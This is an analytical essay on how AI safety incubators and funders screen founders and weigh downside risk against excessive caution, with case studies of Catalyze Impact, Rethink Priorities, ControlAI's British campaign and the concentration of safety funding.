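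In October 2025, critics shifted to attacking the motives and funding of AI safety's supporters. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He meant that the company was scaring people into passing laws that would help it and hurt smaller companies. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation.

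Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about his fears of AI. Anthropic had recently been the only major AI developer to endorse SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation and said he shared Vice President JD Vance's hopes for beneficial AI. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a technology investor, also defended the company. Zeff thought a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't have made an enemy of the federal government.

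That same month, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained why the company had subpoenaed seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Other nonprofits had also opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon said this made OpenAI wonder who was funding them and whether they were working together. OpenAI asked the seven for their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

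Encode had only three full-time employees (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). One was its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said that a sheriff's deputy had knocked on his door with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #15*).

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. He said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Kwon played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

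Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, thought OpenAI wanted to discourage other groups from criticizing it. He pointed out that many people in AI safety also criticize Musk's AI company. The pressure had some effect, since many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted feared retaliation and would speak only anonymously.

That didn't stop Encode. California passed SB 53, which Qureshi, introducing an interview with Encode's founder, counts among the group's victories, along with New York's RAISE Act. Within the Trump administration, Sacks had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex," but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model later led the administration to reconsider its views on AI risk.

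Sacks and Kwon were both complaining about strong organizations. Anthropic is one of the most successful companies in AI, and Encode drew OpenAI's attention by being effective. So better screening of founders would have done little to prevent these attacks. But program staff can influence how easily opponents link one group to another.

Leicht says that senior officials keep track of where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major funders. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and Leicht thinks they did so because they believed ordinary people opposed it. If safety funders had set up groups to organize that opposition, he says, supporters of the proposal could have called it fake, and the senators might have ignored people who really were angry.

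This adds to Leicht's case for visibly distinct groups. He admires Encode, for example, for building on its identity as a youth organization. His account of how officials think is based on informed judgement rather than data. If he is right, a larger field will cope better with a scandal only if its groups have separate donors and supporters.

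## How do incubators and funders screen and advise founders, and does it work?

Founder programs and funders have several chances to stop a harmful project or improve a weak one. They can reject the idea or the founders, send the plan to critics, refuse to fund it, or let a grant run out. Rethink Priorities and Catalyze Impact have both described their methods and early results in some detail. Both got organizations started, but their results don't show whether screening kept harmful ones out.

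### Choosing an idea

In 2023, a team at Rethink Priorities chose ideas for new projects first and looked for founders afterward. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists the team's criteria as potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness, and how easily someone could pilot the idea. Ben Snodin, who led the team, wrote that it gathered about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, and sought founders for four. One founding team was preparing to start in January 2024 on a project to equip university students for careers in US policy.

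Snodin did not say how many ideas the team rejected as potentially harmful. The team compared ideas with a weighted-factor model, which adds up each idea's scores on several criteria, giving some criteria more weight than others. High scores on other criteria can therefore make up for a serious danger. Suppose five criteria count equally, and an idea scores 10 out of 10 for impact, 9 for neglectedness, 8 for cost, 8 for ease of testing and 1 for safety. Its average is 7.2, so it beats an idea that scores 7 on everything.

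A program can prevent this by setting a minimum score for safety before it looks at anything else. 80,000 Hours similarly advises individuals to rule out any option that might do great harm and then pick the best of the rest. It admits that this isn't always possible, because the options with the most potential for good often have the most potential for harm too.

Snodin came to doubt that the weighted-factor model was the best choice. He thought it would have been better to focus on understanding the views of the field's central figures, or perhaps to build deep knowledge of one area, such as US AI policy, before considering ideas. At least once, the team investigated an apparent gap fairly thoroughly and only later discovered how many other projects were already working on it. Possible harms are usually harder to spot than existing projects, so a team of generalists could easily miss them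 too.

The team also found that many of its ideas didn't need a new organization. For example, persuading an existing group to take on a new research agenda would often have been enough. An incubator that reaches this conclusion has done something useful but has no new organization to show its funders.

Catalyze Impact let applicants bring their own ideas. In its proposal on Manifund, a website where people apply publicly for grants, it planned to show the better ideas to a panel of experts with diverse opinions. It would judge ideas by whether they had a clear path to impact, whether they could grow, and how promising the panel found them. Downside risk wasn't one of the criteria, and a harmful project does more harm if it grows. Elsewhere in the proposal, Catalyze listed the risk of incubating organizations that speed up AI capabilities, but rated it unlikely.

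A diverse panel is a sensible response to a problem that Joe raised when Catalyze Impact first announced its plans. Nobody can directly measure whether a safety project will help, so programs rely on proxies, such as whether experts like it. Joe warned that using several proxies doesn't help much if one person invents them all, because they all reflect that person's idea of what matters. He also thought an incubator shouldn't leave these judgements to funders, since it spends more time with the founders and knows more about them.

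### Choosing the founders

Snodin thought that founders of AI projects needed a strong desire to reduce extreme risks, because these projects had an unusually high potential to do net harm. He thought founders also needed to know the field and the people in it. These requirements ruled out many of the experienced entrepreneurs his team had first hoped to recruit.

Catalyze Impact also selected people partly for their values. In its proposal, it sought participants who were altruistic, ambitious and easy to work with, and who cared about reducing the worst risks from AI. When it opened applications for its pilot, it added a "scout mindset," a willingness to look for new arguments and change course when they are good. This may protect against harm better than sincerity does, because a founder who cares deeply about safety but never changes their mind will carry on with a harmful project.

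Open-mindedness is easier to fake on an application form than over several weeks. In the first phase of the pilot, participants worked online on joint projects to find out whether they got along. Catalyze then assessed each pair before inviting them to London for the second phase. If a mentor tells a pair that AI developers could use their safety test to train more capable models, for example, staff can watch whether the pair redesigns the test, offers a good reason not to, or stops inviting that mentor to meetings.

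Screeners need expertise too. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave Catalyze an early grant through Manifund, noted that nobody on its core team seemed to have much experience of making AI safety grants or deciding which problems matter most. He urged Catalyze to weigh each project's safety benefits against its effects on AI capabilities, and recommended that it find an adviser who had evaluated dual-use research, which can advance both.

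Catalyze Impact's pilot included two projects of this kind, one run by Jacques Thibodeau and the other by Ronak Mehta. Both were intended to automate safety research, the type of safety work that overlaps most with capabilities. Thibodeau planned to keep some of his tools private and share them only with vetted researchers, partly because of the danger and partly to protect his company's competitive advantage. Catalyze therefore didn't screen out dual-use work and left the founders to manage the danger, which makes their judgement especially important.

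In its FAQ, Coefficient Giving asks for founders who are ambitious, move quickly and "can ruthlessly prioritize impact." 80,000 Hours warns against what it calls naive optimization, in which someone pursues one goal so aggressively that they damage things they aren't measuring, such as other people's trust. It advises people to be ambitious but not aggressive. A good founder could fit both descriptions, but a funder that looks mainly for speed and drive will also attract people who don't consider who might get hurt.

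Programs that work with slightly older organizations can rely on other people's screening. Constellation wants founders who have already tested their plan with people who know the area, often through another program. It asks for references and invites strong applicants to one or two conversations. Relying on earlier screening works if someone looked for possible harm, but if each program assumes that another has checked, a dangerous project can pass through several of them without anyone examining the danger.

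### What a screen can achieve

In a hypothetical pool of 200 applicants with one project each, ten of the projects would do harm. A screen that catches 70% of the harmful projects would let three through. If it also wrongly rejects 20% of the other 190, it would turn away 38 sound projects and accept 152. The harmful share would fall from 5% of the projects proposed to 1.9% of those accepted.

Whether the screen is worthwhile depends on how much harm the seven harmful projects it rejects would have done. In the earlier portfolio example, each organization did an average of 2 units of good after costs, but a harmful one also did 60 units of damage. Funding all 200 applicants would do 400 units of good and 600 of harm, a net loss of 200. Funding only the 155 that pass the screen would do 310 units of good and 180 of harm, a net gain of 130. If a harmful project did only 6 units of damage, the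 screen would make things worse, because the rejected projects would have done 90 units of good and 42 of harm.

How much a program loses by rejecting sound projects also depends on how many places it has. A program with room for 11 projects would have to turn away most of the 190 sound ones anyway, so it loses little by rejecting 38 of them early, as long as they aren't the best. If it chose its 11 at random, screening first would reduce the chance of including at least one harmful project from 44% to 20%. A funder with more money than good proposals may lose more, because any sound project it rejects may never be carried out.

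The 70% is only an assumption, and real screens could do much worse, because founders of harmful projects usually believe in them and may have impressive records. If the screen caught only 20% of the harmful projects and still wrongly rejected 20% of the sound ones, 8 of the 160 accepted projects would be harmful. The harmful share would still be 5%, the same as if the program had rejected applicants at random.

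A second screen helps if it uses new information. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about one harmful project and 122 sound ones would pass both screens. But if the second reviewers read the same application and share the first reviewers' assumptions, they will probably approve the same three harmful projects. A trial period or a talk with a founder's former colleagues is more likely to reveal something the application doesn't.

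The first screen rejects 45 projects, 38 of which are sound. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a project is dangerous, and other funders would be wrong to treat it as a warning unless they knew the reason. A program could tell them whether it rejected a project because it feared harm or ran out of places.

### Asking people who might object

80,000 Hours tells founders in sensitive areas to consult informed people about a project and, if possible, reach a shared view of its value. It says founders should drop the project if a significant minority of those people still expects it to do significant harm.

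The rule is much less restrictive than letting any adviser block a project. In the earlier example, a founder with a good project and ten fallible advisers dropped it 82% of the time if each adviser had a veto. If stopping it takes three of the ten, the founder drops it only about 20% of the time, and a project as harmful as this one is good almost never goes ahead. If half of the variance in the advisers' errors comes from a shared source, such as a popular essay they have all read, the founder drops about 24% of good projects and goes ahead with about 3% of harmful ones.

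These figures assume that the founder asks whether the project would do harm. 80,000 Hours stresses the difference between people who think a project won't achieve much and people who think it will do damage. Some people will always be unexcited about a new idea, and their doubts are little reason to stop if they haven't thought about it much. But if a trustworthy person is convinced that the project is very harmful, the founder should be much more cautious. So a founder who asks ten people "What do you think?" and hears three lukewarm answers still needs to find out what those three are worried about.

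The rule doesn't specify how many people make a significant minority or who counts as informed. 80,000 Hours suggests giving more weight to people who have made similar judgements well in the past, since in many fields experts predict little better than chance. But the founder usually chooses whom to ask. Someone planning an aggressive publicity campaign could consult ten other campaigners and hear no objections, even though people who negotiate with officials would have objected strongly. A founder program can help by choosing some of the reviewers, including people likely to disagree.

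Programs give founders a lot of advice, though mostly to help their projects succeed. Francesca Gomez, who co-founded Wiser Human during Catalyze's pilot, said weekly sessions with staff and mentors gave her team candid feedback and sharpened its thinking. A mentor who has spent weeks improving a plan may find it awkward to recommend abandoning it, so it may be better to ask someone outside the program whether the project should exist.

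The amount of vetting should also depend on what could go wrong. 80,000 Hours says that someone running a few university events needs little vetting, but someone campaigning for a major change in government policy needs a lot. It also warns that as founders succeed, people become more reluctant to criticize them. A group with 50 staff and influence over hiring elsewhere may hear very few objections, even if it listened carefully to them when it had two staff. 80,000 Hours therefore advises leaders of larger projects to have a board and strong co-founders who can challenge their most important decisions.

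### Getting the money

Open Philanthropy's higher bar for new organizations in 2023 partly reflected a shortage of staff. In her reply to *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ajeya Cotra wrote that she was the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. Her team had no settled policy on new research organizations, so she had to think through each one from scratch. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that his fund would probably also fund more independent researchers before it funded most new organizations.

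Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, has since made grants much easier to approve. It now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator, and it has cut steps that caused delays. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, about as much as in all of 2025. It still expects to reject many good proposals so it can focus on the most important ones.

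Neither this account nor the FAQ for founders mentions a higher bar for new organizations or a specific test for downside risk. The FAQ describes two automatic filters, one for proposals that don't directly address catastrophic risks from AI and one for applications that seem to be written by AI. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, though the strongest may go straight to the meeting. Grantmakers may well discuss possible harm at that point, but with so few people involved in each decision, this depends largely on whether one of them thinks to ask about it.

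The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations. *Closing the LTFF* announced in 2026 that the fund's managers were stepping back, mainly because they had other valuable things to do. The manager who wrote the announcement doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop a deep understanding of the field.

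Many of the grants that most excited the fund's managers also carried the most legal risk for its parent organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism, including grants to individuals and companies and for work close to politics. The manager had gradually adjusted what the fund would consider to what the Centre could handle. This was a kind of screening, but mainly to protect the Centre from legal and reputational risk. How legally simple a project is doesn't determine whether it will be good for the world.

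The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team, which should be able to answer applicants faster but may know less about the work than someone who does it every day. EA Funds expects the new fund's grants to be usually below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. Giving What We Can, which helps donors choose between funds, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one, because the team and scope have changed.

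The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, usually gives a project some money before its main review. Trusted individuals, called speculators, can approve these early grants, and most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. An early grant also guarantees a project a place in the next funding round, where a group of recommenders compares applications. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received an early grant. A round takes six to eight months, so a project can be well under way before the group reaches a decision.

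Manifund lets individual grantmakers, called regrantors, decide which projects to fund, sometimes within days. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Manifund made 234 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. Small grants limit how much money a bad decision can waste, but they can still cause serious harm because some dangerous projects cost little.

Manifund's main protection is making everything public. When Kidd funded Catalyze, he published his reservations and a long list of conflicts of interest. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, which wanted to use an office he had co-founded, and he expected many of its participants to come from MATS. Someone with fewer connections might have been more impartial but would have known much less about the applicants. Publishing the reasons for a grant at least lets others challenge them.

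In 2026, Oliver Habryka launched another platform, which will distribute much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money. *Lightcone Commons* explains that evaluators investigate applications and rank them, and that funders decide which evaluators to trust. Funders cannot block one another's grants, because Habryka wants people with very different views to be able to work together. Evaluators can debate and criticize one another's choices, but a funder who still supports a grant can make it. Funders can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants and decide how much review, if any, those grants need.

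Each evaluator earns 2% of the money that funders give on their recommendation. An evaluator receives $4,000 for persuading a funder to give $200,000, and nothing for persuading them to keep it. If the funder has already decided how much to spend, the evaluator has no financial reason to favor a dangerous project over a safe one. But the fee slightly discourages evaluators from concluding that no project is good enough to fund.

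Catalyze Impact both incubates organizations and matches them with donors. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* describes rounds in which members consider three to six proposals, mostly from Catalyze's own program, and provide around $50,000 to $300,000. Members can decide for themselves or defer to independent experts. The experts are a useful check because an incubator wants its graduates to get funded and will present them favorably.

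### Renewing or ending support

Funders can also give money in stages and learn from each one. Coefficient Giving's smallest grants for founders usually last 9 to 18 months, and the next size up lasts 18 to 36 months. A founder might receive $1 million to develop an idea before asking for another $10 million to expand. If the work proves harmful, the funder can refuse the second grant without having to force the organization to close.

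Staged funding works best against harm that grows with an organization, such as taking too many senior people or gradually turning a safety product into a capabilities product. It does little to stop someone from publishing a dangerous result in the third month. Founders who make good progress can apply for the next stage after only three months, which helps good projects but leaves less time for problems to appear.

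Scheduled reviews make it easier to raise doubts, because nobody has to call a special meeting. Constellation reviews each organization around the fourth month of its six-month residency, to discuss what has changed and what the organization needs next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes past grantees apply again and chooses new recommenders for each round. Someone who had no part in the original decision may find it easier to admit it was a mistake. But a good organization can lose its funding just because the new recommenders have different tastes.

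A review is more likely to lead to action if everyone has agreed beforehand what would be a reason to stop. 80,000 Hours notes that people find it very hard to abandon a strategy or fire colleagues, even when they know something is wrong. For example, a startup that tests whether AI agents can break into computers might agree to stop selling a test if its main customers begin using it for training. Two founders can accept this condition more easily than the leaders of a company whose 30 employees depend on those sales.

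Closing an organization well also takes some planning. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to retire its name because its reputation rested on their judgement, which a new team couldn't inherit. They arranged to oversee up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves and give the rest to the new fund. They also passed most current applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' agreement. A small research group could similarly hand its data and unfinished work to another team.

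Some evidence from business suggests that founder programs can help weak organizations close sooner. Sandy Yu compared startups from business accelerators with similar startups that hadn't attended one, and found that the accelerator startups closed earlier and more often. This is probably because mentors and investors helped founders realize sooner that their ideas weren't working. If the same happens in AI safety, founder programs could free scarce managers and researchers from weak groups more quickly.

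But this benefit may not extend to harmful groups, because a lack of customers or donors only reveals work that nobody wants. A safety startup can have many customers while speeding up AI capabilities, and a nonprofit can please its donors while its campaigns alienate other people. Faster feedback about money and customers might even help such organizations grow. Programs would need to give founders equally fast feedback about the harm they might be doing.

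### What came of Catalyze's pilot

Catalyze asked for $635,000 on Manifund to host up to 20 people. When it was preparing to open applications in 2024, it had raised about $130,000, enough to run a modified version of the program. According to Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring*, over 200 people applied, and the pilot incubated 11 organizations. Participants estimated that the pilot sped up their progress by about 11 months on average, or made it possible for them to found their organization at all.

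The proposal set several targets:

- At least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs of the kind Catalyze wanted would take part.
- At least 30% of the organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year.
- The organizations would do good research within two years, such as presenting at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences.
- At least three in five participants would find a co-founder and still be working with them four months after the program.
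- More than 80% of graduates would recommend the program.
- Participants would meet an average of at least 20 people in AI safety whom they felt comfortable asking for a favor.

To reach the funding target, four of the 11 organizations would have had to raise more than $1 million each. But when Catalyze introduced the 11 in early 2025, ten said how much they were seeking, and only TamperSec, which makes hardware to protect AI chips from tampering, wanted more than $1 million. Catalyze's later report on Manifund highlighted three that had received money from its donors. Luthien, which builds tools for controlling AI systems that might misbehave, had received nearly $190,000, Coordinal Research $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000, about $315,000 in total. These were early figures, and the organizations may have raised more since.

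Catalyze designed the program largely to match co-founders, but seven of the 11 organizations listed only one founder when Catalyze introduced them. Two of those seven founders, Thibodeau and Mehta, then founded Coordinal together, so the program may have led to co-founder matches even after it ended. It is unclear how many of the 11 still exist or have published research.

At the end of the pilot's online phase, 66% of participants thought their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the London phase, 85% thought so. But Catalyze had chosen which pairs went on to London, so the second survey may have left out people who got less out of the first phase. Participants also had to guess how they would have spent the time otherwise, and people who have just started an organization with a program's help are likely to feel grateful, which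 could raise their ratings.

Catalyze could get better evidence by following up with the people it narrowly rejected. If they had founded similar organizations a year later, the program would mostly have helped founders start sooner. If hardly any had founded anything, most of the program's organizations probably wouldn't exist without it. Mehta says he can't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. That makes Catalyze partly responsible for any harm Coordinal does, as well as for the good.

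None of Catalyze's six targets measures whether its organizations do harm. A startup that raised $2 million by selling training environments to AI developers would help meet the funding target, and a paper describing a cheaper way to train models could count toward the research target. If an organization turned out to be harmful, the 11 months that participants saved would mean that the harm started 11 months sooner.

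A program could add a few measures of harm without much expense. Each year, it could ask each organization to list who used its work and for what, and ask independent reviewers whether any of the organizations made things worse. It could also record how many people left safety jobs to join these organizations. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports that include assessments of its grants' impact. Those reports will be much more informative if they identify harmful grants as well as disappointing ones.

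### Why Rethink Priorities stopped incubating

Rethink Priorities' team spent about two and a half years of staff time on incubation between April and December 2023. Besides the project for students, this work led to an AI advocacy project that the team ran itself. Snodin estimated very roughly that five similar people working full-time would launch about two projects a year. By the end of 2023, the team had decided to no longer look for outside founders by default and to consider other ways of supporting important projects, such as running them in-house.

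Funding was the biggest problem. Funders were more skeptical of incubation than Snodin had realized, and they were slow to decide. The team couldn't offer potential founders much financial security, which may have discouraged the most experienced ones. Snodin also thought starting new projects was less valuable when there was so little money to keep them going.

The team had found AI projects harder to incubate than projects on other extreme risks, partly because its members knew less about AI. Most of them were generalists who had worked on extreme risks for one to five years. The pool of founders also seemed weaker than expected, with few candidates who knew much about careers in US policy. Snodin had little confidence in this last judgement because the team had run only one full search.

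He predicted that funding would improve within a year or two, and it did. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and is on track to commit about six times as much in 2026. More funding doesn't solve the other two problems. A new incubator still needs staff who understand the field well enough to recognize a harmful idea, and founders who can carry out a good one.

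Snodin often advised people thinking of starting an incubator to found something else first. People who have built organizations can give better advice, attract stronger founders and raise money more easily. One reader concluded instead that the field could probably launch projects more effectively inside larger organizations, such as established think tanks, that already have staff, money and a reputation. These organizations could still bring in people with incubation experience, and new founders wouldn't have to build everything from scratch.

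## What does too much caution cost?

Funders and advisers can easily be too cautious without noticing, because a harmful organization they backed may eventually make the news, but nobody reports on a good one that never started. Even 80,000 Hours, whose guide to accidental harm contains many of the warnings described so far, lists among its biggest concerns about publishing the guide that it might discourage valuable projects.

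### Holding back young organizations

In 2025, Ryan Kidd complained that AI safety grantmakers had restricted the growth of new organizations, sometimes deliberately. He accepted that this could be right in particular cases, but worried that other founders would stop expecting support for ambitious plans. A founder who thinks a funder will pay for only two new employees won't spend a month planning for twenty. The funder then receives few ambitious proposals and may conclude that founders have no ambitious plans.

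Suppose a group of ten people could double in size every year for three years without getting worse, but its funder lets it grow by only a quarter each year. It ends up with about 20 staff instead of 80. Whether this is a loss depends on what the other 60 people do instead, and on whether the group really could have managed them.

Grantmakers held back because they had too few staff to assess new organizations and had seen grants to inexperienced founders go wrong. 80,000 Hours adds that each newcomer makes a field harder to coordinate, because everyone else has to spend time coordinating with them. It thinks people overestimate the value of growth more often than they underestimate it, since a founder can see new staff and money but not the burden on the rest of the field. Grantmakers may have the opposite bias, because they see the organizations that grew too fast but not what the ones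 they kept small could have achieved.

Kidd runs an organization that benefits when the field grows. His complaint also applies less to 2026 than to 2025, because Coefficient Giving is now paying Redwood Research and Epoch AI to expand quickly. But both already had long records, so their grants are weak evidence of how an unknown founder would fare.

### What delay costs

Waiting does more harm if powerful AI is close. Suppose a safety group's work is useful only until powerful AI arrives. If that is 15 years away, the group loses a thirtieth of its useful life to a six-month delay. If it is three years away, the group loses a sixth, and a founder who first spent three years gaining experience elsewhere would start too late to help. 80,000 Hours generally recommends one to three years of experience but makes an exception for emergencies. During COVID-19, some people who could help had no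 time to train for a year first.

Political opportunities may be even shorter. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model opened a brief window in which policymakers are paying attention but still worry about the wrong risks. A group that spends those months consulting everyone could be ready to act only after officials have moved on. The writer admits a stake in this argument, because the think tank does outreach to policymakers.

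But short timelines also leave less time to repair mistakes. A minister who has a terrible first meeting with an AI safety group may not agree to another before the important decisions are made. Short timelines are therefore a better reason to review projects quickly than to skip review.

### Who listens to warnings?

80,000 Hours expects cautious people to be the most likely to take its advice about accidental harm seriously, even though they need it least. This is a form of adverse selection, in which the people who remain after a warning are riskier on average than the original group.

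In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be founders, 90 are careful, and each has a 2% chance of starting a harmful project. The other 10 are reckless, and each has a 20% chance. A general warning about downside risk deters half of the careful founders and none of the reckless ones. The table compares this with two other approaches.

| Approach | Founders | Harmful projects | Sound projects | Harmful share |
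|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 3.8% |
| A warning deters half of the careful founders | 55 | 2.9 | 52.1 | 5.3% |
| A program turns away half of the reckless founders | 95 | 2.8 | 92.2 | 2.9% |
| Advice halves the careful founders' chance of harm | 100 | 2.9 | 97.1 | 2.9% |

The warning prevents about one harmful project, but it also prevents 44 sound ones. A funder choosing among the remaining founders is more likely to pick a dangerous project than before.

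With the values from the earlier portfolio example, each organization does 2 units of good on average, and a harmful one also does 60 units of damage. Together, the 100 founders do 28 more units of harm than good. After the warning, the net harm rises to 64, because the field loses 90 units of good to avoid 54 units of damage. The warning would be worthwhile only if each harmful project did more than 100 units of damage. Turning away half of the reckless founders would produce a net gain of 22, and better advice would produce a net gain of 26.

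These numbers are invented, and 80,000 Hours' expectation is a judgement rather than a survey result. The example may also understate the benefit of warnings, since a careful founder with a harmful plan should be more likely to give up than one with a safe plan. But even if the warning stopped every careful founder with a harmful plan and half of the other careful founders, the harmful share would be 3.7%, almost the same as with no warning.

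Specific advice can avoid much of this loss. "Don't publish the agent you built for your tests" gives a careful founder something to change, whereas "AI safety projects can backfire" mainly gives them a reason to stay in their current job. Neither will do much about reckless founders, who have to be stopped by someone who can refuse them money or help.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), heard such warnings and went ahead anyway. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) writes that before the group began briefing lawmakers directly, many experts told it that politicians couldn't hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some mentioned downside risks and recommended talking about current issues instead. When Alfour tried to raise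 money, people often asked why ControlAI didn't do something less problematic. He doesn't name these people, so it is hard to know exactly what harm they feared.

Alfour reported in February 2026 that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had backed its campaign. Some of those supporters signed without a meeting, so fewer than three-quarters of the lawmakers it briefed signed. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about 48.5% of the lawmakers who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters signed afterwards. By May 5, ControlAI had 125 signatures. Of these, 93 came from the national parliament, split almost equally between elected MPs and members of the House of Lords, and 32 came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The roughly 46 MPs who signed make up 7% of the House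 of Commons.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and rated it among the fastest in recent British history. They belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their figures mostly support them. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over about 45 members of the national parliament a year, while ControlAI won over about 70 a year with roughly three people doing the work. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, nearly twice as many as ControlAI did in 16. It had the advantage of a familiar issue and a sympathetic press.

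So the people who said politicians wouldn't listen were wrong. It is less clear how much the signatures matter. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a threat to security, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. One reader of Alfour's essay looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The reader also pointed out that 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so getting 35 to sign a statement critical of AI might not be very hard.

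Some lawmakers have since gone further. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this kind very rarely become law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law and a shortage of data centers already amounted to a ban.

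ControlAI was also not the only source of pressure on the government. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also mentions cyberattacks by AI agents on government bodies and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly. By September, the risk of extinction had entered mainstream debate in the United States too (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). British politicians would probably have started discussing superintelligence without ControlAI, though perhaps later and without a bill ready to introduce.

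None of this shows whether the campaign has done more good than harm. We can't tell from a list of supporters whether the other half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed became more hostile, or whether officials now avoid other safety groups. The list does offer some reassurance to anyone worried that AI safety could become a partisan cause, because the supporters of Sobel's bill include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians.

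A campaign can also win support for things its founders didn't intend. Luciana Berger, the House of Lords member leading ControlAI's effort there, told Ahmed that success for her would include guardrails on superintelligence and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). Depending on what Britain built, that investment could make the country safer or add another competitor to the AI race.

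Following the cautious advice also had risks. ControlAI had earlier campaigned against deepfakes, the kind of current issue its advisers preferred. Oliver Habryka called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it was misleading. A group that hides its main concern behind a more respectable one may avoid sounding extreme, but people may trust it less when they find out.

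One success also can't show how often such warnings are right. Groups that drop their plans because of a warning have no results to publish, and those that go ahead and fail have little reason to write about it.

### When a few funders decide

Founders can ignore advice more easily than they can do without money, and most AI safety funding comes from a few sources. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 funders, but its figures are often best guesses and sometimes include the same money twice. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of the roughly $554 million listed for 2025, or 72%. It expects to give $1 billion of about $1.78 billion in 2026, or 56%. By a standard measure, funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it came from 1.8 equally large funders, and that number should rise to about 2.6 in 2026.

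Most of the change comes from two sources. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, may direct $350 million in 2026, up from $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, may give $250 million. Other new funders are less independent than they look. Lightcone Commons, for example, got its initial funding partly from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already pay for much of the field.

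Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the number of funders matters less than whether another funder could take over if an organization's main one left. Often no other funder could, so a single program officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organization survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A funder with this much influence can stop a project without rejecting it, because founders will drop it before they apply.

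Too much caution may have held back right-of-center policy work. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, has told its grantmakers that it isn't the right funder for some of this work. The grantmakers said they could find other donors but were short of good proposals. A critic replied that the grantmakers rarely met people who could do this work, partly because of the funders' earlier choices. Both may be right, since a donor's known reluctance can discourage people from submitting proposals.

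In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving says that new donors can support organizations Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund, and that the grants it can recommend to these donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that estimate is right, some of the best projects depend on finding a donor other than Good Ventures.

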